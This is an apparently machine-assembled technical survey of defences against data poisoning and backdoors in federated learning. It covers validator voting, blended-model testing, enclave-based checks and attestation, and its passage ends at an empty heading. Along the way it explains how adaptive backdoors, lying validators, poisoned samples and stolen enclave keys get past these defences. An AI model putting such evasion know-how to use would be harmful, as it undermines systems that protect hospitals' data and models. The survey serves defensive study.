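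## How clients vote on models, and what happens when they lie

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but the server still receives their sum and can build the next global model from it. Clients can then test that model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a defence against backdoors. Each hospital keeps its films and sends the server only a yes or no vote. However, the server has to rely on voters who may be malicious, and honest voters with different patients may disagree.

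### How BaFFLe works

A round has six steps.

1. The selected clients train, and secure aggregation gives the server their combined update. The server adds it to the global model to form a candidate.
2. The server picks validators at random and sends them the candidate and the last $\ell+1$ models it accepted.
3. Each validator runs these models on its own labelled data and calculates two error rates for every class: the share of its examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get the class's label.
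4. It calculates how each error rate changed from one model to the next. This gives one list of changes for each accepted update and one for the candidate.
5. It votes to reject the candidate if the candidate's list is unusually far from the earlier ones.
6. The server discards the candidate if at least $q$ validators vote to reject it, and starts the next round from the previous model.

Suppose a hospital tests on 100 films. The last accepted model labels four pneumonia films and two tuberculosis films "clear", and three clear films "pneumonia". An attacker then teaches the candidate to label tuberculosis "clear", and it mislabels four more tuberculosis films this way. Accuracy falls only from 91% to 87%, but the changes are concentrated in two of the six error rates. The share of all films that are missed tuberculosis cases and the share wrongly labelled "clear" each rise by 0.04. The candidate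 stands out if earlier updates moved each rate by at most 0.01.

Validators decide what counts as unusual using the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from one another. A factor well above 1 means the point is isolated. The validator votes to reject if the candidate's factor exceeds the average for recent accepted updates.

The method works with secure aggregation because validators see only the combined model, which clients would receive anyway in the next round. A vote also reveals much less than a report for each class. The main overhead is sending the older models. With 20 models of 10 MB each, a validator downloads about 200 MB. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could cut this to 20 MB.

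BaFFLe can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor also changes answers on ordinary inputs. If the backdoor changes the model's label to "clear" only when a film has a white square in the corner, and no validator has such a film, all six error rates may stay the same. Andreina and colleagues designed their test for semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature of the image. In their CIFAR-10 attack, the model learned to label cars in front of a striped background as birds. They suggest that other backdoors may need other tests.

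### How well the votes detected backdoors

The table gives results with $\ell = 20$ and $q = 5$ for three ways of dividing the data between clients and server. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, divided here among 3,550 clients. In the last row, the server votes along with the ten clients.

| Who tests the model | CIFAR-10, clean updates rejected | FEMNIST, clean updates rejected | Attacks missed, both datasets |
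|---|---|---|---|
| Server alone | 11.4–19.3% | 0–17.9% | 0% |
| Ten clients | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten clients and server | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% |

Voting reduces false alarms because several validators have to make the same mistake. If ten validators each wrongly rejected 15% of clean models, and their mistakes were independent, five or more would reject the same clean model in only 1% of rounds. Real validators' mistakes are probably related, since they all test the same model.

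The zero miss rate in the last column is uncertain because it comes from few attacks. Andreina and colleagues describe three poisoned updates in each of five runs, so each setting had at most 15 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent, zero misses in 15 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18%. The result also depends on the history length $\ell$. With $\ell = 10$, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with $\ell = 30$, client voting missed up to 60% on CIFAR-10. An operator who has never observed an attack would struggle to choose the right length.

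The main tests started from a stable model with more than 90% accuracy. Earlier in training, honest updates change the error rates so much that validators can mistake them for attacks. Andreina and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they switched BaFFLe on at round 530 of a new run, after the attacker had poisoned rounds 100 and 300. Those early backdoors faded without any defence, quickly on CIFAR-10 and more slowly on FEMNIST. BaFFLe missed one of the later attacks.

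They also tested an adaptive attacker who checks each poisoned model against the attacker's own data and submits it only if it passes. Client voting missed 11% of these attacks with one division of the data and none with the other two. The server alone missed 33% with two of the three divisions. Client-held data has an advantage over a public archive here because the attacker can't be sure how a model will behave on other clients' private data, but could download a public archive and run the whole test in advance.

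*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against a different adaptive attack, in which the attacker trained the backdoor with a penalty for departing from honest behaviour. The backdoor succeeded on 80% of triggered inputs despite BaFFLe. The timing may explain part of the failure, because *CrowdGuard* began BaFFLe's clean warm-up at round 100, when the model was much less stable than in the original tests. But the paper mainly attributes the failure to BaFFLe examining only the model's final answers, which a backdoor attacker already tries to keep normal on ordinary inputs. That explanation applies at any stage of training.

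### Why honest validators disagree

A hospital with no tuberculosis films can't notice that the model has stopped recognising tuberculosis, so it votes to accept. A hospital with two such films may notice the change but still vote to accept because the change is too small to count as unusual. A chest clinic would notice at once and vote to reject. All three follow the rules, but the clinic's one vote isn't a majority. Hospitals with different labelling conventions can also disagree, because an update that corrects errors at one creates errors at another.

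Honest improvements can divide validators too. Suppose the chest clinic joins the federation and the model quickly learns to recognise tuberculosis. BaFFLe looks for unusual changes in the error rates, including sudden falls, so the hospitals with the most tuberculosis films could vote to reject the update that helps them most.

Andreina and colleagues argue that a simple majority is unsafe for this reason, because attackers gain from every honest mistake. Let $n$ be the number of validators and $m$ the number of liars. Let $d$ be the share of honest validators who detect an attack, and $r$ the share who wrongly reject a clean model. The quorum has to satisfy

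$$m + r(n-m) \;<\; q \;\le\; d(n-m).$$

The left side keeps liars and mistaken validators from blocking a clean model, and the right side ensures that enough honest validators can block a poisoned one. With ten validators, two liars, $d = 0.75$ and $r = 0.125$, any quorum from four to six works. If $d$ falls to 0.5, only a quorum of four works.

Up to half the honest validators missed an attack in the adaptive tests, so Andreina and colleagues estimate that ten validators can include three liars. Their estimate requires only that the honest validators who detect the attack outnumber the liars. With three liars, at least four of the seven honest validators must therefore detect it. If only four do, the quorum must be exactly four, and no honest validator may reject a clean model. The poisoned model would pass with the quorum of five used in most of the experiments.

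### Attacking every round

Kabir and colleagues also object that voting on the combined model allows a denial-of-service attack. An attacker can poison every round, so that validators correctly reject every candidate. BaFFLe then discards the honest updates along with the malicious one each time, and training stops.

If validators reject every model that contains a bad update, attackers can stall training without fooling the validators. When ten hospitals all take part in every round, one attacker can block every round. In a federation of 100 phones with 20 attackers, a random selection of ten phones includes at least one attacker 90% of the time, so only about 48 of 500 rounds would produce a new model. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing which client sent the bad update.

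Andreina and colleagues aimed only to detect a poisoned model so that honest participants could respond. Rieger and colleagues describe one possible response, in which the server retrains with subsets of the clients until it no longer detects a backdoor. With ten hospitals, for example, the server could retrain with the first five. If validators accept the result, the server keeps that model and looks for the attacker among the other five.

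Searching for the attacker this way takes several extra rounds of training each time, during which the honest hospitals in the suspected group contribute nothing. An attacker can behave honestly during the search and resume the attack afterwards. Narrowing the search to one hospital would also reveal that hospital's own update to the server, which secure aggregation was meant to prevent. Repeated rejection is therefore a smaller problem for institutions that can investigate and expel a member than for a federation of anonymous phones.

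### How FLShield tests blended models

FLShield avoids discarding whole rounds by judging updates separately, but sends validators blends of several clients' models, which Kabir and colleagues call representative models. There are two ways to make them. The clustering version groups similar updates and averages each group. The other version makes one blend for each client, combining its update $g_i$ with the other updates that point in a similar direction:

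$$b_i = (1-\tau)\,g_i + \tau\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne i} a_{ij}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\ne i} a_{ij}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, \cos(g_i,g_j))}{\lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

The validator tests the previous global model plus $b_i$. By default $\tau$ is 0.75, so the client's own update makes up a quarter of the blend. In the four-update example, the honest $(3,4)$ becomes $(1.5, 1)$ and the malicious $(8,-6)$ becomes $(2.75,-1.5)$. Each is blended with the honest $(1,0)$, the only other update that points partly in its direction. Kabir and colleagues recommend this version for small federations and clustering for large ones, where making a blend for every client takes too long.

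Validators report how much each blend lowers the loss on each class, compared with the previous global model. In the experiments, clients set aside 30% of their data for validation and used between 10 and 30 examples per class. The server removes reports that differ greatly from the rest and averages the remainder. It then ranks each blend by its worst class and keeps the top half. In the following example with four blends, a positive number means that the loss fell.

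| Blend | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Clear | Mean | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly honest | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B, mostly honest | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| C, mostly malicious | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| D, mostly malicious | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.14 |

Ranking by the mean would keep A and C. Ranking by the worst class keeps A and B, because C and D worsen recognition of tuberculosis. Kabir and colleagues made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 under an attack on images of cars. The final model recognised 83.6% of the cars when the server ranked by the worst class, and 73.0% when it ranked by the mean.

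After choosing the blends, the server takes the original updates behind them, limits their length and averages them, because even a good blend can contain some malicious material. When Kabir and colleagues averaged the chosen blends, the malicious share was only 8.6%, but the backdoor succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 0.43% when they averaged the original updates.

Blending also makes the test more reliable. Without it ($\tau = 0$), validators test each client's own model and the defence fails. Kabir and colleagues explain that a model trained on one client's data performs less predictably on other clients' data, so validators' reports vary more and false reports are harder to detect. Loss is also a better measure than accuracy. When validators reported changes in accuracy, 26% of the malicious blends passed, but when they reported changes in loss, none did.

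Keeping the top half of updates discards honest ones when fewer than half of them are malicious. If 40% are malicious, even a perfect ranking discards one honest update in six, and if none are, it discards half. The chest clinic's update is at particular risk. A blend that lowers the loss on tuberculosis by 0.20 but raises it on pneumonia by 0.02 would rank below B, because its score on its worst class is slightly negative.

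### FLShield and FLTrust with 40% malicious clients

Kabir and colleagues compared several defences when 40% of clients were malicious. In the CIFAR-10 label-flipping test, attackers relabelled cars as trucks in their training data. "Perfect removal" means the server somehow knows which updates are malicious and drops them all.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Cars recognised | Overall accuracy |
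|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.08% | 50.65% | 76.16% |
| FLTrust | 35.26% | 57.20% | 73.77% |
| FLShield, clustering | 5.27% | 81.10% | 78.96% |
| FLShield, one blend per client | 6.14% | 83.60% | 78.66% |
| Perfect removal | 4.46% | 83.60% | 78.76% |

Even with perfect removal, the model mislabels 4.46% of cars as trucks, so the attack can account for less than one percentage point of the error rate under the clustering version. FLTrust blocks little of the attack, probably because most of the attacker's training is honest, which is the reason Lavond and colleagues gave for backdoors.

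The gap is widest on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, attack success was 20.95% with FLTrust and 5.43% with the clustering version of FLShield. On loan records it was 7.22% and 2.56%, respectively, and on handwritten digits both were below 1%. An untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 cut plain averaging to 15.28% accuracy. Against the same attack, FLTrust reached 80.07% and both versions of FLShield reached 80.76%. FLShield's advantage in these tests is therefore mostly against targeted attacks and backdoors.

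The comparison doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from using clients' data, because FLTrust and FLShield also measure different things. FLTrust compares the directions of whole updates, while FLShield measures the loss on each class and acts on the worst one. Applying FLShield's ranking to the server's own root dataset would isolate the effect of the data's source. Kabir and colleagues also wrote their own version of FLTrust for the comparison, so its performance depends partly on their settings.

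### Validators who lie

FLShield's validators report long lists of numbers, which give a liar more options than a single vote would. Kabir and colleagues designed two attacks in which malicious validators can estimate what the honest ones will report. In one, the attackers search for false reports that raise the scores of malicious blends and lower the scores of honest ones, while staying close to the honest average. In the other, they start from their true results and change them slightly to try to move malicious blends into the top half.

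Neither attack helped label flipping on CIFAR-10, where the server still removed every malicious update. The small changes had some effect when the attackers divided a backdoor trigger among themselves and the server used clustering. The server then removed 90% of malicious updates and kept 90% of honest ones, down from 100% for both. The backdoor's success rate rose only from 1.73% to 2.47%.

This result depends on removing outlying reports. Without that step, the small-change attack left a model that recognised 15.7% of cars instead of 83.4%, and the server caught only 10% of malicious updates. Three methods of finding outliers worked equally well, because honest validators' reports were so similar that false ones stood out.

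That similarity may be weaker outside the experiments. Kabir and colleagues gave clients different proportions of each class, but all clients' images of a given class came from the same source. Hospitals with different X-ray machines or labelling rules could honestly report different changes for the same disease. The server might then remove the chest clinic's report as an outlier, or have to tolerate so much variation that it also accepts false reports.

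Any outlier-detection method needs most reports to be honest. If six of ten validators send the same false report, the four honest reports are the outliers.

### The risk of a malicious majority

A federation can have an honest majority overall and still draw a malicious majority of validators in some rounds. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server draws ten validators at random from a large population, the probability of six or more liars is

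$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.0064 .$$

This happens with a probability of about 0.6% per round, or roughly three times in 500 rounds. The probability that it happens at least once in those 500 rounds is 96%. In a federation of exactly 100 clients, the probability per round falls to 0.4%, because each malicious client the server draws leaves fewer in the pool.

| Malicious share of clients | Malicious majority among 10 validators | Expected rounds in 500 | Malicious majority among 25 validators | Expected rounds in 500 |
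|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.07 | below 0.001% | below 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64% | 3.2 | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 30% | 4.7% | 24 | 1.7% | 9 |
| 40% | 17% | 83 | 15% | 77 |

Enlarging the panel makes a malicious majority much less likely when attackers are few, but helps very little when they approach half of all clients. In FLShield's tests, 40% of clients were malicious. At that share, a random panel of ten would have a malicious majority in one round out of six, so FLShield's good results against lying validators should not be expected in those rounds.

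In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) make a similar calculation for the clients who train. They conclude that if 10% of clients are malicious, each round has 30 participants and the defence tolerates up to 40% malicious participants, an attack will very probably succeed within 25,000 rounds. However, they add up the probabilities of drawing nine or more malicious participants, and nine is only 30% of the round. Exceeding 40% takes 13, which has about a 6% chance of happening at least once in 25,000 rounds. The general point still holds, because a long training run gives the attacker many chances at an unlikely draw.

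Mistakes by honest validators increase the risk much further. Suppose again that 20% of clients are malicious and that five of ten votes are needed to reject a model. If every honest validator detects the attack, a poisoned model passes only when at least six of the ten validators lie, which happens in 0.6% of rounds. If each honest validator independently misses one attack in five, the poisoned model passes in 11% of rounds. If each misses half, it passes in 63%. The accuracy of honest validators can therefore matter more than the chance of selecting too many malicious ones.

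Liars can also vote against clean models. With a quorum of five, five liars are enough to block an honest round, and that many are drawn 3.3% of the time, or in about 16 of 500 rounds. Blocking a round only slows training, whereas accepting one poisoned model can be enough to install a backdoor. In BaFFLe, the accepted model also joins the history that validators use to judge later models. An attacker can keep submitting poisoned updates until a favourable panel is drawn, and each failed attempt results only in another rejected round.

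In a federation of ten hospitals, all ten can validate every time, so two malicious hospitals always have two of the ten votes. The risk of randomly drawing too many malicious validators mainly affects large federations, which can reduce it by drawing more validators.

### What blending hides

Kabir and colleagues tested whether a malicious validator could use gradient inversion to rebuild training images from FLShield's blends. They scored how different the rebuilt images looked from the originals, so a lower score means a closer match. The average score was 0.48 for a single client's update, computed on 16 images, and 0.61 for a blend from the clustering version. When the attacker also knew the labels and some internal statistics of the model, the closest match scored 0.09 for a single client's update and 0.48 for a blend.

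Blending therefore defeated this attack on 50 CIFAR-10 images, but unlike differential privacy, it provides no guaranteed limit on what a stronger attacker could learn.

A validator that sees all the blends might also be able to recover the original values. Suppose three hospitals hold the values 5, 7 and 11, and each blend is a quarter the hospital's own value and three quarters the average of the other two. The blends are 8, 7.75 and 7.25. Their sum, 23, is also the sum of the original values. A validator that knows how the blends were made can calculate each hospital's value as three times the sum minus eight times that hospital's blend. For the first hospital, this gives $69 - 64 = 5$.

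FLShield's blending method is harder to reverse because its weights depend on the lengths and directions of the hidden updates. A validator would have to estimate the weights, although a malicious client knows its own update and could start from that. The inversion test attacked individual blends, so it remains an open question whether this approach would work with real models.

Unusual clients get the least protection. If no other update points even partly in the same direction as the chest clinic's, there is nothing to blend it with. Clustering has a similar problem if it puts the clinic in a group by itself, because the "blend" is then the clinic's own model. A minimum group size would prevent this but would force the clinic into a group with hospitals whose updates differ from its own.

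### Later designs

*FedVal* tests models on the server instead of having clients vote. The server holds a small validation set, with as few as ten examples per class in some tests, and uses it to compare each client's model with the average client on every class. It gives more weight to updates that help classes on which the global model does badly. It tries several strengths for this adjustment and keeps the one that produces the lowest validation loss.

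Clients have no vote with which to overrule the server, and training still converged when 80% of them were malicious. The weighting also helped rare classes, raising accuracy on FEMNIST's lower-case letters, the least common group, from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. An update like the chest clinic's could gain influence under this rule if the server has tuberculosis films to test it on. The method of Valadi, Qiu and colleagues avoids the risk of lying validators, but it requires finding representative data for the server.

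In *FIDELIS* (2025), clients still do the checking, but they start from a public dataset. Each client trains its own "judge", a model that detects unusual updates, so no single trusted party has to supply the detector. The client first trains an ordinary model on the public data and records nine statistics of its gradients for every batch, such as their mean, spread and range. It then summarises each statistic over the batches with five numbers, which gives 45 numbers per training run. The judge learns what normal training looks like from many of these simulated runs.

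This should make honest judges agree more often than validators who use only their private data, but they may also make the same mistakes. Voting can correct independent mistakes, but not those caused by a gap in the shared data. For example, if the public archive has no tuberculosis cases, every judge learns what normal training looks like without tuberculosis, and all of them may find the chest clinic's update suspicious.

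*PoCQ* (2026) deals more directly with lying. In its design, which has no central server, each participant checks the updates of a few others and publishes every decision with evidence that others can recompute or challenge. Others can therefore expose a false verdict even if the validator who gave it belongs to a local majority. The method needs no shared validation dataset and doesn't retrain the models it checks. It took half as long as the fastest earlier method in the comparison, and 92% less time than one that retrains.

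Public evidence helps only if others can repeat the calculation. If a hospital rejects a model because it performs poorly on private medical images, other hospitals can't check that decision without access to the images.

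## Running the check inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that runs a program on encrypted memory. Even someone who fully controls the machine's operating system should be unable to read what is inside. A hospital could therefore let others test its model, or test models on its films, without revealing the model or the films. Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to server processors that protect a whole virtual machine, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do.

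### What attestation shows

Before a hospital sends anything to an enclave on someone else's machine, it needs to know which program the enclave is running. It can check this through remote attestation, which has four steps.

1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
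3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.
4. If they match, the hospital opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

The hospital still has to trust whoever reviewed the program, because attestation can't show that the code is free of mistakes. It also has to trust the chip's maker. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) points out that TDX depends on Intel's supply chain and firmware, and that SEV-SNP depends on AMD's security processor and its system for distributing keys. Finally, attestation covers the program but not the data that the machine's owner feeds into it, so a malicious validator can run the correct program on mislabelled films.

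### CrowdGuard's hidden-layer measure

CrowdGuard, a defence that Rieger and colleagues designed mainly for federations of institutions, puts an enclave at the server and one at every client. Each hospital loads its films into its own enclave. After training, the hospital encrypts its model for the server's enclave, which forwards all the models to the validators' enclaves. These test the models and return votes. The server's enclave then discards the rejected models and averages the rest. Neither the operator nor any validator sees another hospital's model. The clients also attest the server's enclave, so a dishonest operator can't send fake models to probe their films.

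Although a backdoor can leave the model's answers on ordinary films unchanged, Rieger and colleagues argue that installing it still changes how some neurons inside the network respond to those films. The validator therefore records the output of every layer. For film $s$, model $m$ and layer $l$, let $d_{s,m,l}$ be the distance between the layer's output in that model and its output in the global model, and let $v$ be the validator's own model. The validator computes

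$$r = \frac{d_{s,m,l}}{d_{s,v,l}}, \qquad h = \operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2 .$$

Suppose a layer shifts by 0.20 in the validator's own model, 0.22 in another honest model and 0.30 in a backdoored one. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.5, so $h$ is 0.01 for the honest model and 0.25 for the backdoored one. Dividing by the validator's shift removes changes that any training would cause, and squaring makes large deviations stand out.

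The validator averages $h$ separately over the films of each class, because films of different classes activate different neurons. With ten classes and six layers, this gives 60 numbers per model. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of these numbers that differs most between models, which reduces each model to one value. The validator does this twice, once with cosine distance to detect changes in a layer's direction, and once with Euclidean distance to detect changes in its size as well.

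### Removing suspect models

CrowdGuard assumes that most models are honest and treats the median value as honest. If every model is honest, the values above the median should be spread in the same way as those below it. The validator compares the means, variances and whole distributions of the two sides in three separate tests, each at a 1% significance level. Two further rules check for single outliers. If any of the five checks detects a problem, the validator splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests again.

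Repeating the test matters when attackers install different backdoors. Suppose the models from six honest hospitals have values near 1, two attackers' models have values of 3, and another two attackers' models have values of 9. The first split groups the 3s with the honest models and removes only the 9s, and the second split then removes the 3s.

Honest validators will sometimes reject honest models. One of the outlier rules uses a box plot. With the usual limits, a box plot flags one or more values as outliers in at least about 13% of samples of 20 normally distributed values. The server therefore has to correct honest mistakes as well as false votes.

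Each validator sends a list with one accept or reject vote per model. The server splits the lists into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common list in the larger one. Suppose nine of 20 validators are malicious and vote to accept everything, while two of the 11 honest validators each miss a different poisoned model. In a model-by-model majority vote, each of those two models would get ten votes to accept and ten to reject, and both would pass. CrowdGuard instead discards the nine false lists and adopts the list that the other nine honest validators agree on.

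The margin is small when attackers are this numerous. If the nine dishonest validators copy the correct list except for one poisoned model, and two honest validators happen to miss that same model, the false list has 11 supporters and wins.

### CrowdGuard's results

In the main comparison, 20 clients each held 2,560 CIFAR-10 images of a single class. Nine were malicious and used the adaptive backdoor attack that got past BaFFLe.

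| Defence | Backdoor success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 62.0% |
| Plain averaging | 80% | 61.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

CrowdGuard removed all 9 poisoned models and kept all 11 honest ones. Rieger and colleagues report the same perfect score for evenly and unevenly divided data, for MNIST, for several kinds of backdoor, and for 100 clients, 49 of them malicious. In the most extreme case, each of ten clients held a single class that no other client had, and four of the ten were malicious. This suggests that the method can distinguish an unusual hospital from a malicious one, which Krum and the median can't do.

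The table's comparison covers only one round, however, so it tests only nine poisoned models. CrowdGuard's scores were perfect except in the first round of training from random parameters. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the paper's summary of results lists every honest model as rejected. The backdoor had no effect either way.

Rieger and colleagues say the defense resists adaptive attackers partly because the attackers don't know other clients' data. This protection may be weaker when the clients are hospitals that treat similar patients.

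Testing 20 models took 29.5 seconds inside an SGX enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same processor without the enclave and 12.8 seconds with a graphics processor (GPU). Running the images through the models took about two thirds of the enclave's time, and attestation took 0.1 seconds. A hospital with 20,000 films would need about eight times as long for the same network, which is still short compared with training. Transferring the models is a bigger obstacle for large federations. If every client tests every model, 20 clients need 400 transfers per round and 1,000 clients need a million.

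### DiverseFL's separate reference for each client

Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution*, put the enclave at the server and move the data there. Before training, each client sends the enclave a random 1% to 3% of its examples. In each round, the enclave trains the current global model on each client's sample separately and obtains a guiding update $\tilde g_j$ for client $j$. The client's actual update $g_j$ has to pass two tests:

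$$\tilde g_j \cdot g_j > \epsilon_1, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{\lVert g_j\rVert}{\lVert \tilde g_j\rVert} < \epsilon_3 .$$

With $\epsilon_1 = 0$, the first test rejects updates that point away from the guiding update. The second rejects updates that are much longer or shorter than the guiding update. The server gives equal weight to every update that passes.

This design, called DiverseFL, suits non-identical data because it doesn't compare hospitals with one another. FLTrust gave the honest update $(3,4)$ no weight when its single reference came from a mismatched archive. In DiverseFL, each hospital's reference comes from its own films, so there is no distribution mismatch, only sampling noise. The table applies the tests to the same four updates, with invented guiding updates and a permitted length ratio of 0.5 to 2.

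| Update | Sample the client supplied | Guiding update | Dot product | Length ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$ | honest | $(2.5, 4.5)$ | 25.5 | 0.97 | kept |
| $(1,0)$ | honest | $(1.1, 0.2)$ | 1.1 | 0.89 | kept |
| $(-10,0)$ | honest | $(2,1)$ | −20 | 4.5 | rejected |
| $(8,-6)$ | honest | $(2,1)$ | 10 | 4.5 | rejected |
| $(8,-6)$ | poisoned | $(7,-6)$ | 92 | 1.1 | kept |

The last row shows the design's main weakness. An attacker can relabel tuberculosis as "clear" in both its sample and its training data. The guiding update and the actual update then agree, so the enclave accepts the malicious update. The average of the three accepted updates is $(4, -0.67)$, while the honest average is $(2,2)$. An honest majority of clients wouldn't prevent this, because the server checks each client separately.

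Even an honest sample only loosely limits an attack. The attacker could shorten $(8,-6)$ to $(3.2,-2.4)$ and pass both tests. FLTrust reduces the weight of an update that points partly sideways, but DiverseFL gives it full weight.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that experts inspect the samples before training begins. If the US National Institutes of Health ran a federation of hospitals, for example, its experts could do this. However, the experts would then see the private films that the enclave was supposed to hide. Prakash and colleagues also suggest that a pre-trained model inside the enclave could check the labels instead, but it would have to recognise every disease in the samples. A later version of the design relies on clients supplying clean samples at the start, even if they become faulty during training. This is a reasonable assumption if a hospital has a software error, but not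 if a client is a deliberate attacker.

### DiverseFL's results

The experiments used 23 clients, five of them malicious, and sorted the data by class so that most clients held only one or two classes. The malicious clients sent random noise, constant values or reversed updates, or trained on wrong labels. Prakash and colleagues compared DiverseFL with a server that knows which clients are malicious and drops them. With 3% samples, DiverseFL almost matched that server's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 1% samples, it did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 but clearly beat FLTrust, even though FLTrust's root dataset was a random sample of all the training data.

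The direction test accounted for most of the filtering. In 1,000 rounds of the wrong-label attack on MNIST, the dot product was positive in every round for the ten honest clients shown. For the three malicious clients shown, it was positive in one, one and three rounds. The negative products in the other rounds imply that the malicious clients had supplied correctly labelled samples, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a client supplies a poisoned sample.

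DiverseFL also blocked a backdoor that got past FLTrust, in which attackers labelled every frog image as a ship. The attackers had greatly enlarged their updates, which the length test is designed to catch, so the result is weaker evidence that DiverseFL would block subtler backdoors. They were also the only clients with frog images, so the model could not learn to recognise frogs from honest clients.

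The enclave's speed was limited by its 128 MB of memory, which was too little to hold the larger network efficiently, and it processed clients one at a time. It could still prepare guiding updates for 119 to 490 clients with 1% samples, or 38 to 105 with 3% samples, before the clients finished training. But the clients were Raspberry Pi 3 computers. Hospital servers would finish much sooner, so the enclave could prepare updates for fewer of them in time.

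A sample that the client sends only once can go out of date, just as a public archive can, and honest updates may then drift away from the guiding updates.

### What leaves the enclaves

An enclave hides a calculation, but its output can still reveal private data.

| | CrowdGuard | DiverseFL |
|---|---|---|
| Private data inside | Other clients' models and the validator's own films | Samples of every client's films |
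| What the enclaves release | The new global model | Each client's guiding update, in the 2020 version |
| What the machine's owner gains by breaking in | At a validator, other hospitals' models | At the server, the films themselves |

CrowdGuard's global model still carries information about the clients. Rieger and colleagues do not analyze attacks on it because, they argue, averaging hides which client contributed what. That protection weakens as more models are voted out, because fewer remain to be averaged.

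The 2020 version of DiverseFL reveals more to the server, which compares the updates outside the enclave and so receives both the client's update and the guiding update. On CIFAR-10, a 1% sample is about 22 images, and the server would see a fresh update computed from the same 22 images in every round. Gradient inversion works better on a batch this small, although the convolutional networks in these tests make it harder. The later version closes this leak by moving the comparison and the averaging into the enclave.

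### Memory and hardware availability

Newer processors have largely removed the memory limit. While comparing two models, CrowdGuard stores 94,218 numbers per CIFAR-10 image. That is nearly 1 GB for 2,560 images, too much for the 128 MB of protected memory in DiverseFL, but Rieger and colleagues used a server with 128 GB. Larger images and networks would need more, but an enclave can limit memory use by processing the models one after another.

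DiverseFL needs an enclave only at the server, so any device can take part, but CrowdGuard needs one on every validator's machine. That requirement is harder to meet when the clients are phones, because many have suitable hardware but their manufacturers restrict which programs can use it. Rieger and colleagues suggest letting only some clients vote, which brings back the risk that most of the voters are malicious.

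### Attacks on current enclaves

In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers an enclave's secrets from physical or timing effects, such as which parts of memory the program uses. Rieger and colleagues exclude these attacks from their threat model, arguing that known attacks extract less than 100 bytes per second, too slow to steal a neural network. At 100 bytes per second, extracting a 10 MB model would take more than a day, but extracting a 32-byte key would take less than a second. They acknowledge that a stolen key could let an attacker imitate an enclave.

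In October 2025, researchers showed that such keys can be stolen from current server processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a small device between a memory module and the motherboard to record encrypted traffic. The device costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, which Rieger and colleagues had suggested using to speed up CrowdGuard.

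A malicious hospital with a stolen key could run an ordinary program that passes attestation as a CrowdGuard enclave. The server would then send that program every other hospital's model in readable form.

The manufacturers don't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but says physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. Similar attacks earlier in 2025 worked on third-generation Xeons, including the one used in CrowdGuard's experiments. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves should guard against. His objection applies directly to CrowdGuard, where the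 potential attacker owns the machine and so has both the physical access and the control of the operating system that the TEE.fail attack requires.

Keeping outsiders away from the hardware doesn't stop software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites attacks that step through a TDX virtual machine's execution and monitor its cache use. Manufacturers often patch software flaws, so a federation would need to check that every enclave runs current firmware. It would also need to be ready to exclude chips whose keys have leaked.

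Enclaves still make spying harder, and a curious employee is unlikely to attach a device to a server's memory. Enclaves protect least against a participant willing to tamper with its own hardware. Hospitals could rent enclaves in a data centre that none of them controls, but CrowdGuard's validators would then have to send their films off site and trust the data centre's staff.

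## Checking updates with encrypted computation

Cryptography can replace trust in an enclave's chip with trust that the operators of several computers won't all collude. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from secret inputs and learn only the agreed output. A federation could use it to test one hospital's update on another hospital's films without revealing the update or the films. This is much slower than working on unencrypted data, so most systems instead check whether an update meets simpler rules, such as a limit on its size.

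### Secret sharing

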